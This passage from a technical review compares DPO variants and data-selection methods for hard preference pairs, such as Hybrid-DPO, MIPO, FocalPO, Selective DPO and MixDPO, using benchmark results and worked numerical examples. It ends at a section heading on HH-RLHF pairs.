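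In the main comparison by Yuan and colleagues, SimPO scored higher than DPO on Arena-Hard and on both the length-controlled and raw AlpacaEval win rates for each of four starting models. The advantage was less consistent when they trained the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. SimPO led DPO on length-controlled win rate (52.1% to 50.4%) but trailed on raw win rate (46.4% to 49.2%) and Arena-Hard (33.9% to 35.5%).

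### How much of Hybrid-DPO's gain comes from hard pairs

The cleanest test of Hybrid-DPO is a pair of runs by Yuan and colleagues that differed only in the loss. Ranking accuracy ended at 55.9% with DPO and 60.4% with plain Hybrid-DPO. On AlpacaEval prompts, the judge preferred the Hybrid-DPO model's answers to the DPO model's 55.9% of the time.

The average policy margin on the held-out hard pairs also rose faster and further with Hybrid-DPO. The paper doesn't report the number of corrections, but it can be roughly estimated from the accuracy figures. If half the held-out pairs were hard and both methods retained the same number of easy ones, a 4.5-point gain in accuracy would mean a correction rate 9 points higher. The difference would be smaller if Hybrid-DPO retained more easy pairs, and larger if it retained fewer.

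The paper's headline result is a 41.2% average relative improvement over DPO. That figure averages 12 ratios, one for each combination of starting model and benchmark measure, so gains from low starting scores weigh heavily. A rise from 7.9% to 13.9% on Arena-Hard counts as a 76% improvement, while a rise from 41.3% to 46.2% on AlpacaEval counts as 12%. The average gain is about 9 percentage points.

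The 41.2% also comes from a version of the method with two additions. Its reference model is a checkpoint already trained with SimPO, and its loss subtracts a further 10 from every pair's margin, which Yuan and colleagues call a home advantage. When they removed both additions in an ablation on the two Llama 3 models, the average lead over DPO across four AlpacaEval scores fell from 8.9 points to 4.7. Changing how the loss treats hard pairs therefore accounted for only about half of the lead in this ablation.

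The gain may come with worse performance in mathematics, although Yuan and colleagues say that Hybrid-DPO maintains or improves performance on all the other tasks they tested. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Hybrid-DPO scored 49.7% in the Llama 3 8B base setting, compared with 54.7% for DPO, and 70.3% in the Instruct setting, compared with 73.5%. The differences on Mistral 7B were a point or less. SimPO also scored lower than DPO on the two Llama models, at 50.4% and 71.3%, so the SimPO-trained reference model may be the cause.

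### A gradual version: MIPO

Jang (2024), in *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)*, had already proposed a softer form of the same idea. MIPO works with log-probabilities per token. Let K be the average reference margin, the chosen response's log-probability per token under the reference model minus the rejected one's. The loss is

**loss = −log σ( beta × (average policy margin − log(1 + e^K)) )**

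When K is large and positive, log(1 + e^K) is close to K, and the loss resembles a length-averaged DPO. When K is very negative, the term is close to zero, and the reference model has almost no effect on the loss. Yuan and colleagues also give a smoothed version of Hybrid-DPO. With its threshold at zero, it has the same form as MIPO's term, except that it uses summed log-probabilities and has a sharper transition.

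Per-token margins are small, so the transition between the term's two extremes matters. The term is 0.69 when K is zero, and it stays well away from both extremes while K is a fraction of 1. MIPO therefore acts partly like SimPO, in that it requires a substantial margin for every pair. It still favours hard pairs as training goes on. At a beta of 5, the bottom of the range Jang recommends, an easy pair with a K of +0.5 starts with a weight of 0.91 and a hard pair with a K of −0.5 starts with 0.99. After both average margins have risen by 0.5, the easy pair's weight has fallen to 0.47 and the hard pair's only to 0.91.

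Jang tested whether this changes which pairs improve by sorting held-out pairs by K and comparing the average margins of the top and bottom 20% before and after training. With DPO, the margin rose considerably in the top group and fell in the bottom group. With MIPO, it rose slightly in the top group and clearly in the bottom group. The pattern was the same for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

Jang's results are some of the most direct evidence that changing the loss can redirect training towards hard pairs. They also reflect worse on DPO than the runs tracked by Chen and colleagues, in which DPO moved most hard training pairs in the right direction, but not far enough. In Jang's held-out pairs, the bottom group moved in the wrong direction on average under DPO.

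However, the comparison favours MIPO by using length-averaged margins, which MIPO trains on and DPO does not. Suppose DPO lowers the log-probability of a 50-token chosen response by 10 and that of a 200-token rejected response by 15. The summed margin, which DPO optimises, rises by 5. The average margin falls by 0.125, because the chosen response loses 0.2 per token and the rejected one only 0.075. Some of the pairs that appear to get worse under DPO may therefore have improved on the summed margin. Jang also gives the result as a chart of average changes, so it is unclear how many pairs in the bottom group MIPO moved into the right order.

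On AlpacaEval, Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on UltraFeedback pairs had a length-controlled win rate of 34.1% with MIPO and 25.1% with DPO. With pairs built from the model's own responses, the gap was much smaller (43.6% with MIPO and 40.3% with DPO), and SimPO scored higher than both, at 44.7%.

### Rewarding the right order directly

Yang and colleagues started from the RLHF objective instead of the DPO loss. Their Constrained Preference Optimization (2026) adds a bonus to that objective, equal to a constant γ times the average policy margin over the preference pairs. Despite the name, this version is a reward for ranking pairs correctly and not a strict constraint. It leads to a DPO loss with an extra margin:

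**loss = −log σ( beta × relative margin − γ × (1/p + 1/q) )**

Here p and q are the reference model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. Yang and colleagues prove that if γ is large enough, the optimal policy ranks every pair in the dataset correctly. How large it must be depends on the worst pair. In their main experiments they used γ = 0.25, which scored best in a sweep, so the benchmark results don't test the guarantee.

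The margin is usable only with rescaled probabilities, such as per-token averages, because a response with a log-probability of −50 has a 1/p of about 5 × 10²¹, which would overwhelm everything else in the loss. Swapping p and q leaves the margin unchanged, so a hard pair and an easy pair with the same two probabilities get the same margin. With per-token averages of 0.50 and 0.55, both pairs start with a weight of 0.72, compared with 0.50 under DPO. The method strengthens the training signal on every pair and makes it last longer, which helps hard pairs but doesn't target them. When Yang and colleagues say that it gives "hard pairs" a larger margin, they mean pairs in which both responses are improbable.

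On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.1% with DPO to 26.6%, and the Arena-Hard score from 28.9% to 32.6%. The 90% confidence intervals for the two Arena-Hard scores just miss each other. Much larger differences appeared with the deliberately worsened reference models:

| Share of data used to worsen the reference | DPO, length-controlled | Constrained Preference Optimization |
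|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

A newer model, GPT-4.1, judged these runs, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. But it judged both methods in the table, and the gap of 8 to 12 points between them suggests that an extra margin helps most when the reference model is poor.

The paper's only pair-level count comes from the same runs. It is the share of training pairs whose policy margin lies between the reference margin and zero. After rising early, this share dropped quickly with Constrained Preference Optimization and much less with DPO. It nearly measures how many hard pairs training corrects, because every pair in that interval is a hard pair that remains uncorrected. But it omits hard pairs whose margins have fallen below where they began, so it gives only an upper limit on corrections. For example, if 53% of all pairs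 were hard and 10% were in the interval, training could have corrected at most 81% of the hard ones. The chart also gives no information about easy pairs.

A second version of the method enforces a minimum margin. Yang and colleagues have no reward model to estimate how much better the chosen response is, so they assume the least favourable case. The reference margin in the DPO loss then becomes a smooth version of the larger of the reference margin and the required minimum. This loss is algebraically the same as the smoothed Hybrid-DPO loss, so two teams reached the same formula in 2026, one by repairing the weights and the other by constraining the RLHF objective.

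Yang and colleagues did not train a model with this second version, but they tested a similar loss, DPO with negative reference margins set to zero. It scored 23.9% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, against 34.0% for Constrained Preference Optimization with the same judge. The same loss, called plain Hybrid-DPO, beat DPO by 28.8% to 24.3% in Yuan and colleagues' Llama 3 8B base setting. The two results do not contradict each other, because Yang and colleagues did not include a DPO model in their comparison. Their comparison suggests that a push on all pairs can improve generated answers more than a push on hard pairs alone.

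### Changing the reference model

Developers can also keep the DPO loss and change the model that supplies the reference margin. A stronger reference model ranks more pairs correctly, so fewer pairs have a negative margin, though about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs were still hard for the SimPO-trained model that Yuan and colleagues examined. In their ablation, using the SimPO-trained reference instead of the ordinary one raised Hybrid-DPO's length-controlled win rate from 29.3% to 34.7% in the Llama 3 8B base setting and from 45.3% to 49.5% in the Instruct setting.

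If the policy still starts from the ordinary fine-tuned model, a stronger reference reduces the number of hard pairs and also changes the weights from the first step, because the relative margin no longer starts at zero. Suppose the policy begins with a margin of −7 on two pairs, and the stronger reference model has a margin of +3 on one and −20 on the other. At a beta of 0.1, the first pair starts with a weight of 0.73 and the second with 0.21. DPO therefore gives much more weight to the pairs that the stronger model has learned to rank than to those it has not.

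Pre-DPO, a 2025 method by Pan and colleagues, deliberately uses this effect through what it calls a guiding reference model. Yuan and colleagues describe this reference model as an implicit way of reweighting the pairs. Pre-DPO combines the two strategies in this section, since it gives more weight to hard pairs that another model has learned and less to the rest. Yuan and colleagues did not include Pre-DPO in their benchmark comparison, so its scores cannot be compared with the others there.

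Trust-region DPO updates the reference model during training. When the current policy becomes the new reference, every relative margin returns to zero and every weight to 0.5. For example, a hard pair whose margin has risen from −20 to −10, and whose weight has fallen to 0.27, returns to a weight of 0.5. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, this method raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 24.3% to 31.8% in the Llama 3 8B base setting and from 22.6% to 24.9% in the corresponding Mistral setting. The drawback is that the reference constrains the policy less, because each update also lets easy pairs drift from a new starting point.

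### Giving wrongly ranked pairs less weight

*FocalPO* takes the opposite view of the result from Chen and colleagues. If DPO rarely corrects wrongly ranked pairs, the effort it spends on them may be wasted. The method adapts focal loss, a technique from computer vision that concentrates training on the examples a classifier gets wrong, and reverses its direction. Let P be the probability inside the DPO loss, σ(beta × relative margin). The FocalPO loss is

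**loss = −P^γ × log P**

with γ set to 0.05. When P is near 1, the factor P^γ is also near 1 and the loss hardly changes. As P approaches zero, the factor shrinks and the pair counts for less. Differentiating gives a weight of

**P^γ × (1 − P) × (1 + γ log P)**

where 1 − P is DPO's own weight.

P depends on the relative margin, so "wrongly ranked" here means wrong by implicit reward. Chen and colleagues, whose finding motivates the method, were counting pairs that are wrong by likelihood. The two groups are very different, as these weights at a beta of 0.1 show:

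| | Reference margin | Policy margin | DPO | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pair, start | −20 | −20 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Easy pair, start | +20 | +20 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Hard pair, improving | −20 | −10 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Easy pair, slipping | +20 | +10 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

FocalPO treats the hard and easy pairs identically at the start of training. Later, it counts the hard pair that has improved as correctly ranked, even though the policy still prefers the rejected response, and keeps nearly all of that pair's DPO weight. The easy pair that has slipped loses the most weight because FocalPO counts it as wrongly ranked, although the policy still prefers the chosen response. FocalPO therefore reduces the weight of pairs on which the policy has got worse since training began, whichever response the policy prefers.

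The change is also small, with FocalPO's weight within 7% of DPO's for any pair with a positive relative margin. At a γ of 0.05, the weight peaks when P is about 0.1, which at a beta of 0.1 means a relative margin of about −22. Pairs that are wrong by implicit reward still get more weight than pairs that are right, though the difference is smaller than under DPO. The paper, by contrast, says that the method gives its highest weights to pairs with reward margins close to zero and shifts attention to pairs the model already ranks correctly.

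*FocalPO* compares DPO with two variants that emphasise opposite kinds of pairs. One multiplies the loss by P^0.05, as above. The other multiplies it by 1 − P, which emphasises pairs with the wrong implicit reward. The first did better than DPO and the second did worse. This fits the idea that emphasising wrongly ranked pairs is counterproductive, but the variants also differ in strength. At a P of 0.73, the second halves DPO's weight, from 0.27 to 0.13, while the first lowers it by only 3%. A fair test would need a mild version of each. Even that would not show whether emphasising hard pairs helps, since neither variant distinguishes them from easy pairs at the start of training.

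On Llama 3 8B Instruct, FocalPO scored 54.7% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with 48.2% for DPO. On Mistral 7B, the scores were 22.5% and 20.6%. FocalPO also beat DPO in 11 of 12 results in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, but trailed the full version of Hybrid-DPO in all 12. The 6.5-point gain on Llama is still surprisingly large for such a small change in the weights, and part of it may come from the search over learning rates or from chance.

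Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicFocalPO*, argue that a fixed emphasis is wrong because the model's ability to learn changes during training. Their method first concentrates on correctly ranked pairs, then gradually brings in harder ones. It resembles methods that reorder the training data, but it changes the weights within the loss instead. They report better results than DPO and FocalPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, using the same two starting models as *FocalPO*. If their method keeps FocalPO's definition of a correct ranking, it cannot favour easy pairs at the start of training, because every pair begins with a P of one half. It would instead favour whichever pairs improve first.

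### Why opposite changes can both beat DPO

The two strategies conflict less than they seem to because they measure errors differently. Hybrid-DPO gives more weight to pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly by likelihood, while FocalPO gives less weight to pairs that are ranked wrongly by implicit reward. A hard pair that is improving therefore gets more weight under Hybrid-DPO and about the same weight as before under FocalPO, so a single loss could combine the two.

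The benchmarks also measure the quality of generated text, not ranking accuracy, and the γ experiment showed that the two can move in opposite directions. A method can therefore score higher on AlpacaEval because it corrects more pairs, because it corrects fewer pairs but harms the writing less, or for reasons unrelated to hard pairs.

One such reason is the overall strength of training. Hybrid-DPO raises the weight on nearly half the pairs, so it trains the model more strongly overall at the same learning rate. FocalPO slightly lowers the weight on all pairs. Raising the weights will help if the DPO baseline is undertrained, and lowering them may help if it is overtrained. Yuan and colleagues matched the learning rate in their controlled runs, but this does not match the overall strength of training.

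The baselines certainly differ. The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the same starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Source | Training pairs | DPO | SimPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang | UltraFeedback | 25.1% | – | MIPO, 34.1% |
| Jang | Model's own responses | 40.3% | 44.7% | MIPO, 43.6% |
| *FocalPO* | Model's own responses | 48.2% | 53.7% | FocalPO, 54.7% |
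| Yuan and colleagues | Model's own responses | 40.9% | 46.0% | Hybrid-DPO, 49.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Model's own responses | 25.1% | 25.9% | Constrained Preference Optimization, 26.6% |

DPO's score ranges from 25% to 48% across these papers, a spread more than twice the largest gain that any of the methods shows over it. *FocalPO* and Yang and colleagues name the same dataset, in which a reward model called ArmoRM scored the responses, yet their DPO results are 23 points apart. The best method in one paper would score far below the DPO baseline in another. Comparisons within a paper are more reliable, but they depend on how well its authors tuned the baseline. To guard against a weak baseline, Jang used the published scores for DPO and SimPO wherever they were higher than those from the new runs.

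Answer length also affects the measured gains. In the Mistral 7B Instruct setting, Hybrid-DPO raised the raw win rate from DPO's 31.4% to 47.9%, but the length-controlled rate only from 35.1% to 38.9%, so most of the raw gain probably reflects longer answers. On Llama, FocalPO's gain was larger after adjusting for length, at 6.5 points compared with 2.3 on raw win rate.

Jang, Yuan and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and *FocalPO* all report win rates, but none gives a correction rate or a retention rate. *FocalPO* does not measure rankings. The other three each chart something close to corrections: average margins in the top and bottom fifths, average margins on hard pairs, and the share of pairs improved but still wrong. Only Yuan and colleagues also report overall ranking accuracy for their new loss and for DPO under the same settings. *DynamicFocalPO* reports its improvement as benchmark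 scores. Deng and colleagues consider ranking accuracy critical to how well offline methods work, and argue that existing margin designs waste training effort.

There is reasonably good evidence that losses that push harder on hard pairs can move them, since charts from three teams agree on the direction. For FocalPO, there is no evidence either way. Its weights are so close to DPO's that it probably corrects about as many pairs, and its higher win rates are no reason to think that leaving hard pairs alone improves a model.

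## Experiments that remove, select or reorder hard pairs

Developers can also keep the DPO loss and change which pairs the model trains on. Dropping a pair is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so FocalPO's lower weights are a milder form of dropping pairs. Most teams got better models by training on the easier pairs in a dataset, but one got better models by training on the harder pairs. The teams define "hard" differently, which explains some of the difference in their results.

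### Dropping the pairs a model learns late

Gao and colleagues call a pair hard if the model learns it late or has a high held-out loss on it. Because the order of learning was so stable across runs, they built a filter on it, called Selective DPO:

1. Split the dataset into random halves and train a DPO model on each. Do this three times, which gives six models.
2. Score each pair by its average loss under the three models that did not train on it.
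3. Keep the half of the pairs with the lowest loss, and train the final model on them with DPO, from lowest loss to highest.

Training the six scoring models costs as much as three passes through the full dataset.

At the paper's beta of 0.01, a loss of 0.8 in step 2 corresponds to a relative margin of about −20, so training on other pairs moved this pair's margin about 20 in the wrong direction. Selective DPO therefore drops the pairs whose margins improve least from training on other pairs, which can include pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly.

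To test whether hard pairs do harm, Gao and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets. They compared random order, easy-to-hard order, and the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs in shuffled order. Training on the easier pairs gave better results for every model on both datasets. The shuffled selection did about as well as the sorted pairs, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs rather than from the order.

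The full method gave these results on UltraFeedback:

| Starting model | Measure | DPO | SimPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1% | 21.5% | 27.1% |
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 12.5% | 20.8% | 28.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 16.6% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 18.2% | 22.0% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 15.5% | 20.3% | 25.3% |
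| Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard | 15.9% | 23.4% | 24.1% |

The AlpacaEval gains probably overstate the method's benefit a little. Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off from their earlier experiment, which used the same 805 questions with a different judge, and they acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses. On Arena-Hard, which has different questions, the method still beat DPO by 7 to 8 points, but it beat SimPO by less than one point.

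Dropping half the data also lowered mathematics scores. On GSM8K, the Mistral model scored 14.5% after Selective DPO and 30.4% after DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute this to two factors: many of the dropped pairs involve mathematics, and the model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that was marked wrong. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Llama 3 8B lost 6 points, while Gemma 2 9B lost less than one.

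### Model size and the point where hard pairs start to hurt

Gao and colleagues explain their results by model capacity. They argue that the hardest pairs are beyond what the model can do, so a larger model should be able to use more of them. To test this, they trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on about 7,000 pairs, sorted from easy to hard. They measured win rate at several points during training and fitted a parabola to the results of ten runs per size. The fitted win rate peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model.

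A peak partway through training could also mean that the model has trained for long enough. Varying the learning rate on Mistral 7B neither reduced nor delayed the decline. That counts against a simple timing explanation, although the check was not repeated at each Qwen size.

Most pairs that were easy for a smaller model were also easy for a larger one. A 7-billion-parameter model still benefited from training on pairs in the order computed for a 3-billion-parameter model, but slightly less than from its own order. Difficulty therefore seems to depend partly on the pair and partly on the model.

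The trend is plausible, but it rests on one model family, one small dataset and three model sizes. Extending it to much larger models would be a guess. A pair may have high held-out loss because the model's capacity is limited or because the pair contradicts the rest of the data. A larger model might handle either problem better.

### Small score gaps favour the easy pairs

In three other studies, a pair is hard when a reward model or a language model gives its two responses similar scores. All three found that DPO does better on pairs with wide score gaps.

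Gou and Nguyen (2024) ran the oldest of these experiments in *Mixed Preference Optimization*. They sampled two responses to each HH-RLHF prompt from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and used a reward model to score and label them. They classed the roughly 20,000 pairs with a score gap above 2 as easy. DPO on the easy pairs alone produced answers with an average reward of 1.907, compared with 1.859 for DPO on all 80,000 pairs.

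That difference is small compared with the 2.513 that PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached in the same paper. The result shows that the 60,000 hard pairs added nothing useful, but it is weak evidence that they did harm. The same reward model sorted the pairs, labelled them and graded the final answers. It matched the human label on only 73% of HH-RLHF test pairs, so many of its labels for small-gap pairs were probably close to guesses.

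The prompts from the hard pairs were still useful. PPO did better with all the prompts than with only the easy or only the hard ones, because it learns from new answers and needs no labelled pairs. Gou and Nguyen therefore ran DPO on the easy pairs, then PPO on the hard prompts with the DPO model as its reference, which raised the average reward to 2.801.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three bands by its recorded rating gaps and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Win rates and implicit-reward accuracy during training both fell steadily from the widest band to the narrowest. Because the three runs used the same number of pairs, the amount of data can't explain the result.

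The scores in both studies may be wrong, in which case a "small gap" partly reflects the scorer's mistakes. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, by Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, tried to remove this problem and settle the contradictory findings by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth. They used the oracle's score gaps to select pairs for training reward models, for DPO and for GRPO. Easier pairs gave better results throughout, especially for smaller starting models, and still did so when the reward estimates were noisy. The easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute.

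This is the best evidence that a wide quality gap helps, because it covers three kinds of training and controls the quality of the scores. The stronger effect in smaller models also fits the Qwen results. However, we cannot tell from a wide quality gap whether the reference model ranks the pair correctly, as in the autumn leaves example.

### The case for training on the hardest tenth

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached the opposite conclusion. They defined a hard pair as one with a small implicit-reward gap, which is beta times the relative margin. They measured this gap with an existing DPO-trained Llama 3 8B model and its SFT checkpoint. They then trained a different model, the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B, on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

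The gap is signed, so the method picks the pairs with the most negative gaps first. On these pairs, the scoring model moved towards the rejected response during its own training.

Qi and colleagues compared their selection with the full dataset, a random 10% of it, and three other selection methods. Two of these, ZIP and DiverseEvol, came from work on instruction tuning. ZIP selects text that is hard to compress, and DiverseEvol selects varied examples. They call the third method SDPO and attribute it to Gao and colleagues. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO. Before DPO, the model scored 2.57%.

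| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | SDPO 10% | Smallest-gap 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000 pairs) | 17.84% | 16.58% | 16.58% | 17.92% |
| Skywork (77,000) | 18.13% | 19.60% | 17.46% | 20.56% |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 18.44% | 17.53% | 16.69% | 18.41% |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 18.74% | 18.57% | 18.09% | 19.85% |

The smallest-gap selection beat the random one on all four datasets, by an average of 1.1 points. On 805 questions, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the result on any single dataset is not convincing, but the agreement across all four is some evidence of a real effect. The random tenth gave 93% of the improvement over the untrained model, so choosing pairs well mattered much less here than training on some pairs at all.

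They also trained reward models on each selection. The smallest-gap tenth again beat the random tenth on all four datasets, but it beat the full data on only one. On Skywork, the smallest-gap tenth reached 61.4% accuracy on reasoning questions, compared with 63.4% for a random tenth and 83.5% for the full data, so the loss came mainly from using less data.

The theoretical argument for the method is incomplete. Qi and colleagues conclude that small-gap pairs offer the strongest training signal because, among pairs with positive gaps, DPO's gradient weight is largest when the gap is near zero. But those weights apply to the model that scored the pairs, not to the new model, which, like any DPO policy, starts out weighting every pair equally.

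In one of their own tests, the pairs with the very lowest gaps appeared to be poor training data. The reward model trained on the 5% of SHP pairs with the lowest gaps scored 62.8% on RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 70.1% for the full dataset. Having too few pairs probably doesn't fully explain the lower score, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the 10% of UltraFeedback that gave 73.3%.

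### Supervised training on small-gap pairs

Both sides of this argument either drop a pair or train on it in the same way as every other pair. Pang and colleagues propose training differently on the hard pairs. When two responses are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, a problem known as likelihood displacement. Their method, MixDPO, is meant to avoid this by first applying DPO to pairs with a wide rating gap, then using supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the rest.

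By Pang and colleagues' counts, 18,653 of the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback (31%) have a gap below 1, although they say that about half do. The share reaches half only for gaps below 1.5.

By default, MixDPO sends only the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5 to supervised fine-tuning. The results for Llama 3 8B depend heavily on this threshold:

| Training | Pairs given supervised fine-tuning | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
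|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond SFT | – | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO | 0 | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| MixDPO, gap below 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.42% | 36.65% |
| MixDPO, gap below 1 | 18,653 | 6.48% | 25.47% |
| MixDPO, gap below 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.80% | 2.61% |

Supervised fine-tuning helps on the pairs with the smallest gaps, but using it on half the dataset removes the benefit of preference training. This agrees with another run, in which supervised fine-tuning on every chosen response left the model worse than before. The gain also depends on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the MixDPO version of Llama 3 8B won 16.6% of comparisons, while the DPO version won 20.4%.

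Another run swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, so that DPO trained on the hardest and supervised fine-tuning on the next hardest. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.42% to 8.72%. This fits the claim that DPO on the smallest gaps does damage, but the drop is large for a swap of two neighbouring tenths, and some of it may be variation between training runs. The standard errors Pang and colleagues report cover the choice of test questions, not that variation.

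MixDPO also beat Selective DPO in their tests, but one comparison looks unreliable. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, their Selective DPO run scored 3.25%, while plain DPO scored 19.53%. A gap that large looks more like the result of a failed training run than of removing hard pairs.

### Easy-to-hard order and mixed batches

Curriculum learning keeps all the pairs but presents the easy ones first. Pang and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback from wide to narrow rating gaps and found that DPO worked better in this order than in random order. They also compared three ways of finishing the sorted run: continuing with DPO on the small-gap pairs, stopping before them, and switching to supervised fine-tuning. They attribute separate improvements to the sorting and the switch. The switch mainly raised the length-controlled win rate, with little loss in the raw win rate.

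Sorting pairs from easy to hard may work partly by reducing how much the model learns from the hard ones. Pang and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate as training proceeds. If the rate falls to zero over a single run, the last half of the steps accounts for about 18% of the learning rate summed over all steps, and the last 12% for only about 0.3%. The hardest pairs would then barely affect the model. Training from hard to easy, or with a constant learning rate, would separate the effect of order from the effect of smaller updates.

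Gao and colleagues found little benefit from ordering the pairs once they had removed the hard ones. They also tested whether the decline at the end of a sorted run came from the model forgetting the easy pairs. Mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch did not improve the results, so forgetting is an unlikely cause.

Gou and Nguyen obtained a lower reward, 2.32 instead of 2.80, when they reversed the two stages of their method. This is weak evidence about the effect of pair order, because the reversal also put PPO before DPO.

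*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) does nearly the opposite of a curriculum by spreading easy and hard pairs across every batch. Its algorithm sorts the pairs by reward margin, assigns them to batches in turn, and then swaps pairs between batches whenever this increases the total variance within batches. The reward margin here is the policy margin, so a pair with a negative margin before training is hard in the sense used for counting corrections.

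Suppose four pairs have margins of −30, −10, +10 and +30, and each batch holds two. Grouping neighbouring margins gives {−30, −10} and {+10, +30}, each with a variance of 100. Assigning the pairs to batches alternately gives {−30, +10} and {−10, +30}, each with a variance of 400. One swap then produces {−30, +30} and {−10, +10}, with variances of 900 and 100. This is the highest possible total, and both batches now have an average margin of zero. In general, raising the total variance within batches makes their averages more alike, so no update comes mainly from hard pairs or mainly from easy ones.

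High-variance batches gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained on HH-RLHF a steadier loss and better answers than low-variance batches did. The complete method also filters the data and adds a loss term that rewards larger margins. On models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, it raised length-controlled win rates by an average of 3.4 points and raw win rates by an average of 5.2. Those averages reflect all three changes combined, so they do not measure the effect of mixing alone.

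### How much disagreement remains after matching

The next table sets out the comparisons that bear on which pairs to use for DPO.

| Source | Meaning of "hard" | Comparison | Better pairs for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gou and Nguyen | Small reward-model gap | Easiest 20,000 against all 80,000 | Easy, slightly |
| Pang and colleagues | Small rating gap | 5,000 pairs from each of three bands | Easy |
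| Wibisono and colleagues | Small gap under an oracle | Easier against harder pairs | Easy |
| Gao and colleagues | High held-out DPO loss | Easiest half against all | Easy |
| Qi and colleagues | Small relative margin under another DPO model | Hardest tenth against a random tenth and all | Hard, slightly |

All three studies favour easy pairs when "hard" means a small gap in quality scores. The only disagreement is between Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues, because one team discards the kind of pair that the other selects. Their measures of difficulty are nearly the same, since a small or negative relative margin produces a high DPO loss.

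Both teams ran experiments on UltraFeedback with the same labels, training method and benchmark questions, so their results can be compared. Gao and colleagues found that training Llama 3 8B on the easy half of the pairs beat training it on the full data by 6.7 points. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, training on the hard tenth tied with training on the full data and beat training on a random tenth by 0.9 points. These results could both be true, since a small set of hard pairs can match the full data even if an easy set would do better.

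The dataset sizes still differ, at about 30,000 selected pairs against 6,000, and so do the starting models, the judges and the models that scored the pairs. Qi and colleagues describe their SDPO baseline as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Selective DPO chooses pairs by their held-out loss, so the baseline's poor scores are not a fair test of Selective DPO.

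On balance, the evidence favours easy pairs for DPO. The effects favouring easy pairs are larger and appear under several definitions of difficulty. The result favouring hard pairs is small and lacks the most informative control, the easiest tenth under the same scoring model. Training the same starting model separately on the easiest, the hardest and a random tenth of UltraFeedback would resolve most of the remaining uncertainty.

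### What happens to the dropped pairs

Once a hard pair is removed from training, the model can learn to rank it correctly only from similar pairs. This is unlikely with Selective DPO, which removes the pairs that improved least when the model trained on other data.

Ru and colleagues' filter comes closest to removing pairs that are hard in the sense of having a negative reference margin. They train a proxy model on the full dataset, then remove pairs whose margin was negative in the base model and is even lower in the proxy. A pair that goes from −8 to −12 is removed, while one that goes from −8 to −3 passes this step. They regard the removed pairs as probable noise. Label error is a good reason to drop a pair, but a falling margin doesn't show whether the label is wrong or the model failed to learn a correct preference.

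A further step is meant to remove some of the pairs whose margins stay close to zero, but the printed formula keeps most of those and removes most pairs with large margins. With a threshold of 10 and a scale of 5, it keeps about 98% of pairs with a margin of 0 and about 2% of pairs with a margin of 20. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check the released code.

Gao and colleagues, Qi and colleagues, and Gou and Nguyen did not measure how the final model ranked the pairs they had left out. Gao and colleagues found better implicit-reward accuracy on test examples after Selective DPO, but that does not show whether the model ranked the dropped half correctly. Pang and colleagues kept their small-gap pairs in training but did not test whether supervised fine-tuning put them in the right order. Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses barely changed ranking accuracy in Chen and colleagues'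 models, so there is little reason to expect that it did.

Future counts need to include the dropped pairs, because dropping them can raise the correction rate even when training corrects no additional pairs. If a dataset has 500 hard pairs and training corrects 50, the correction rate is 10%. If the developer first drops 300 of the pairs that would have stayed wrong, and training corrects the same 50, the rate among the remaining 200 is 25%.

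## What the resistant pairs contain: evidence from labels and annotators

The contents of hard pairs determine whether it matters that a method drops them or fails to correct them. If a pair's label is reversed, the model does better to keep its own ranking. Pairs with sound labels can also resist training. Raters may disagree about them, the better response may be much longer, another model may have written the responses, or the responses may differ mainly in ways unrelated to quality. Several of these causes can apply to one pair, and the evidence for each comes from different datasets and models, so it can't be combined to estimate what percentage of hard pairs each cause explains.

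### Nine pairs from HH-RLHF

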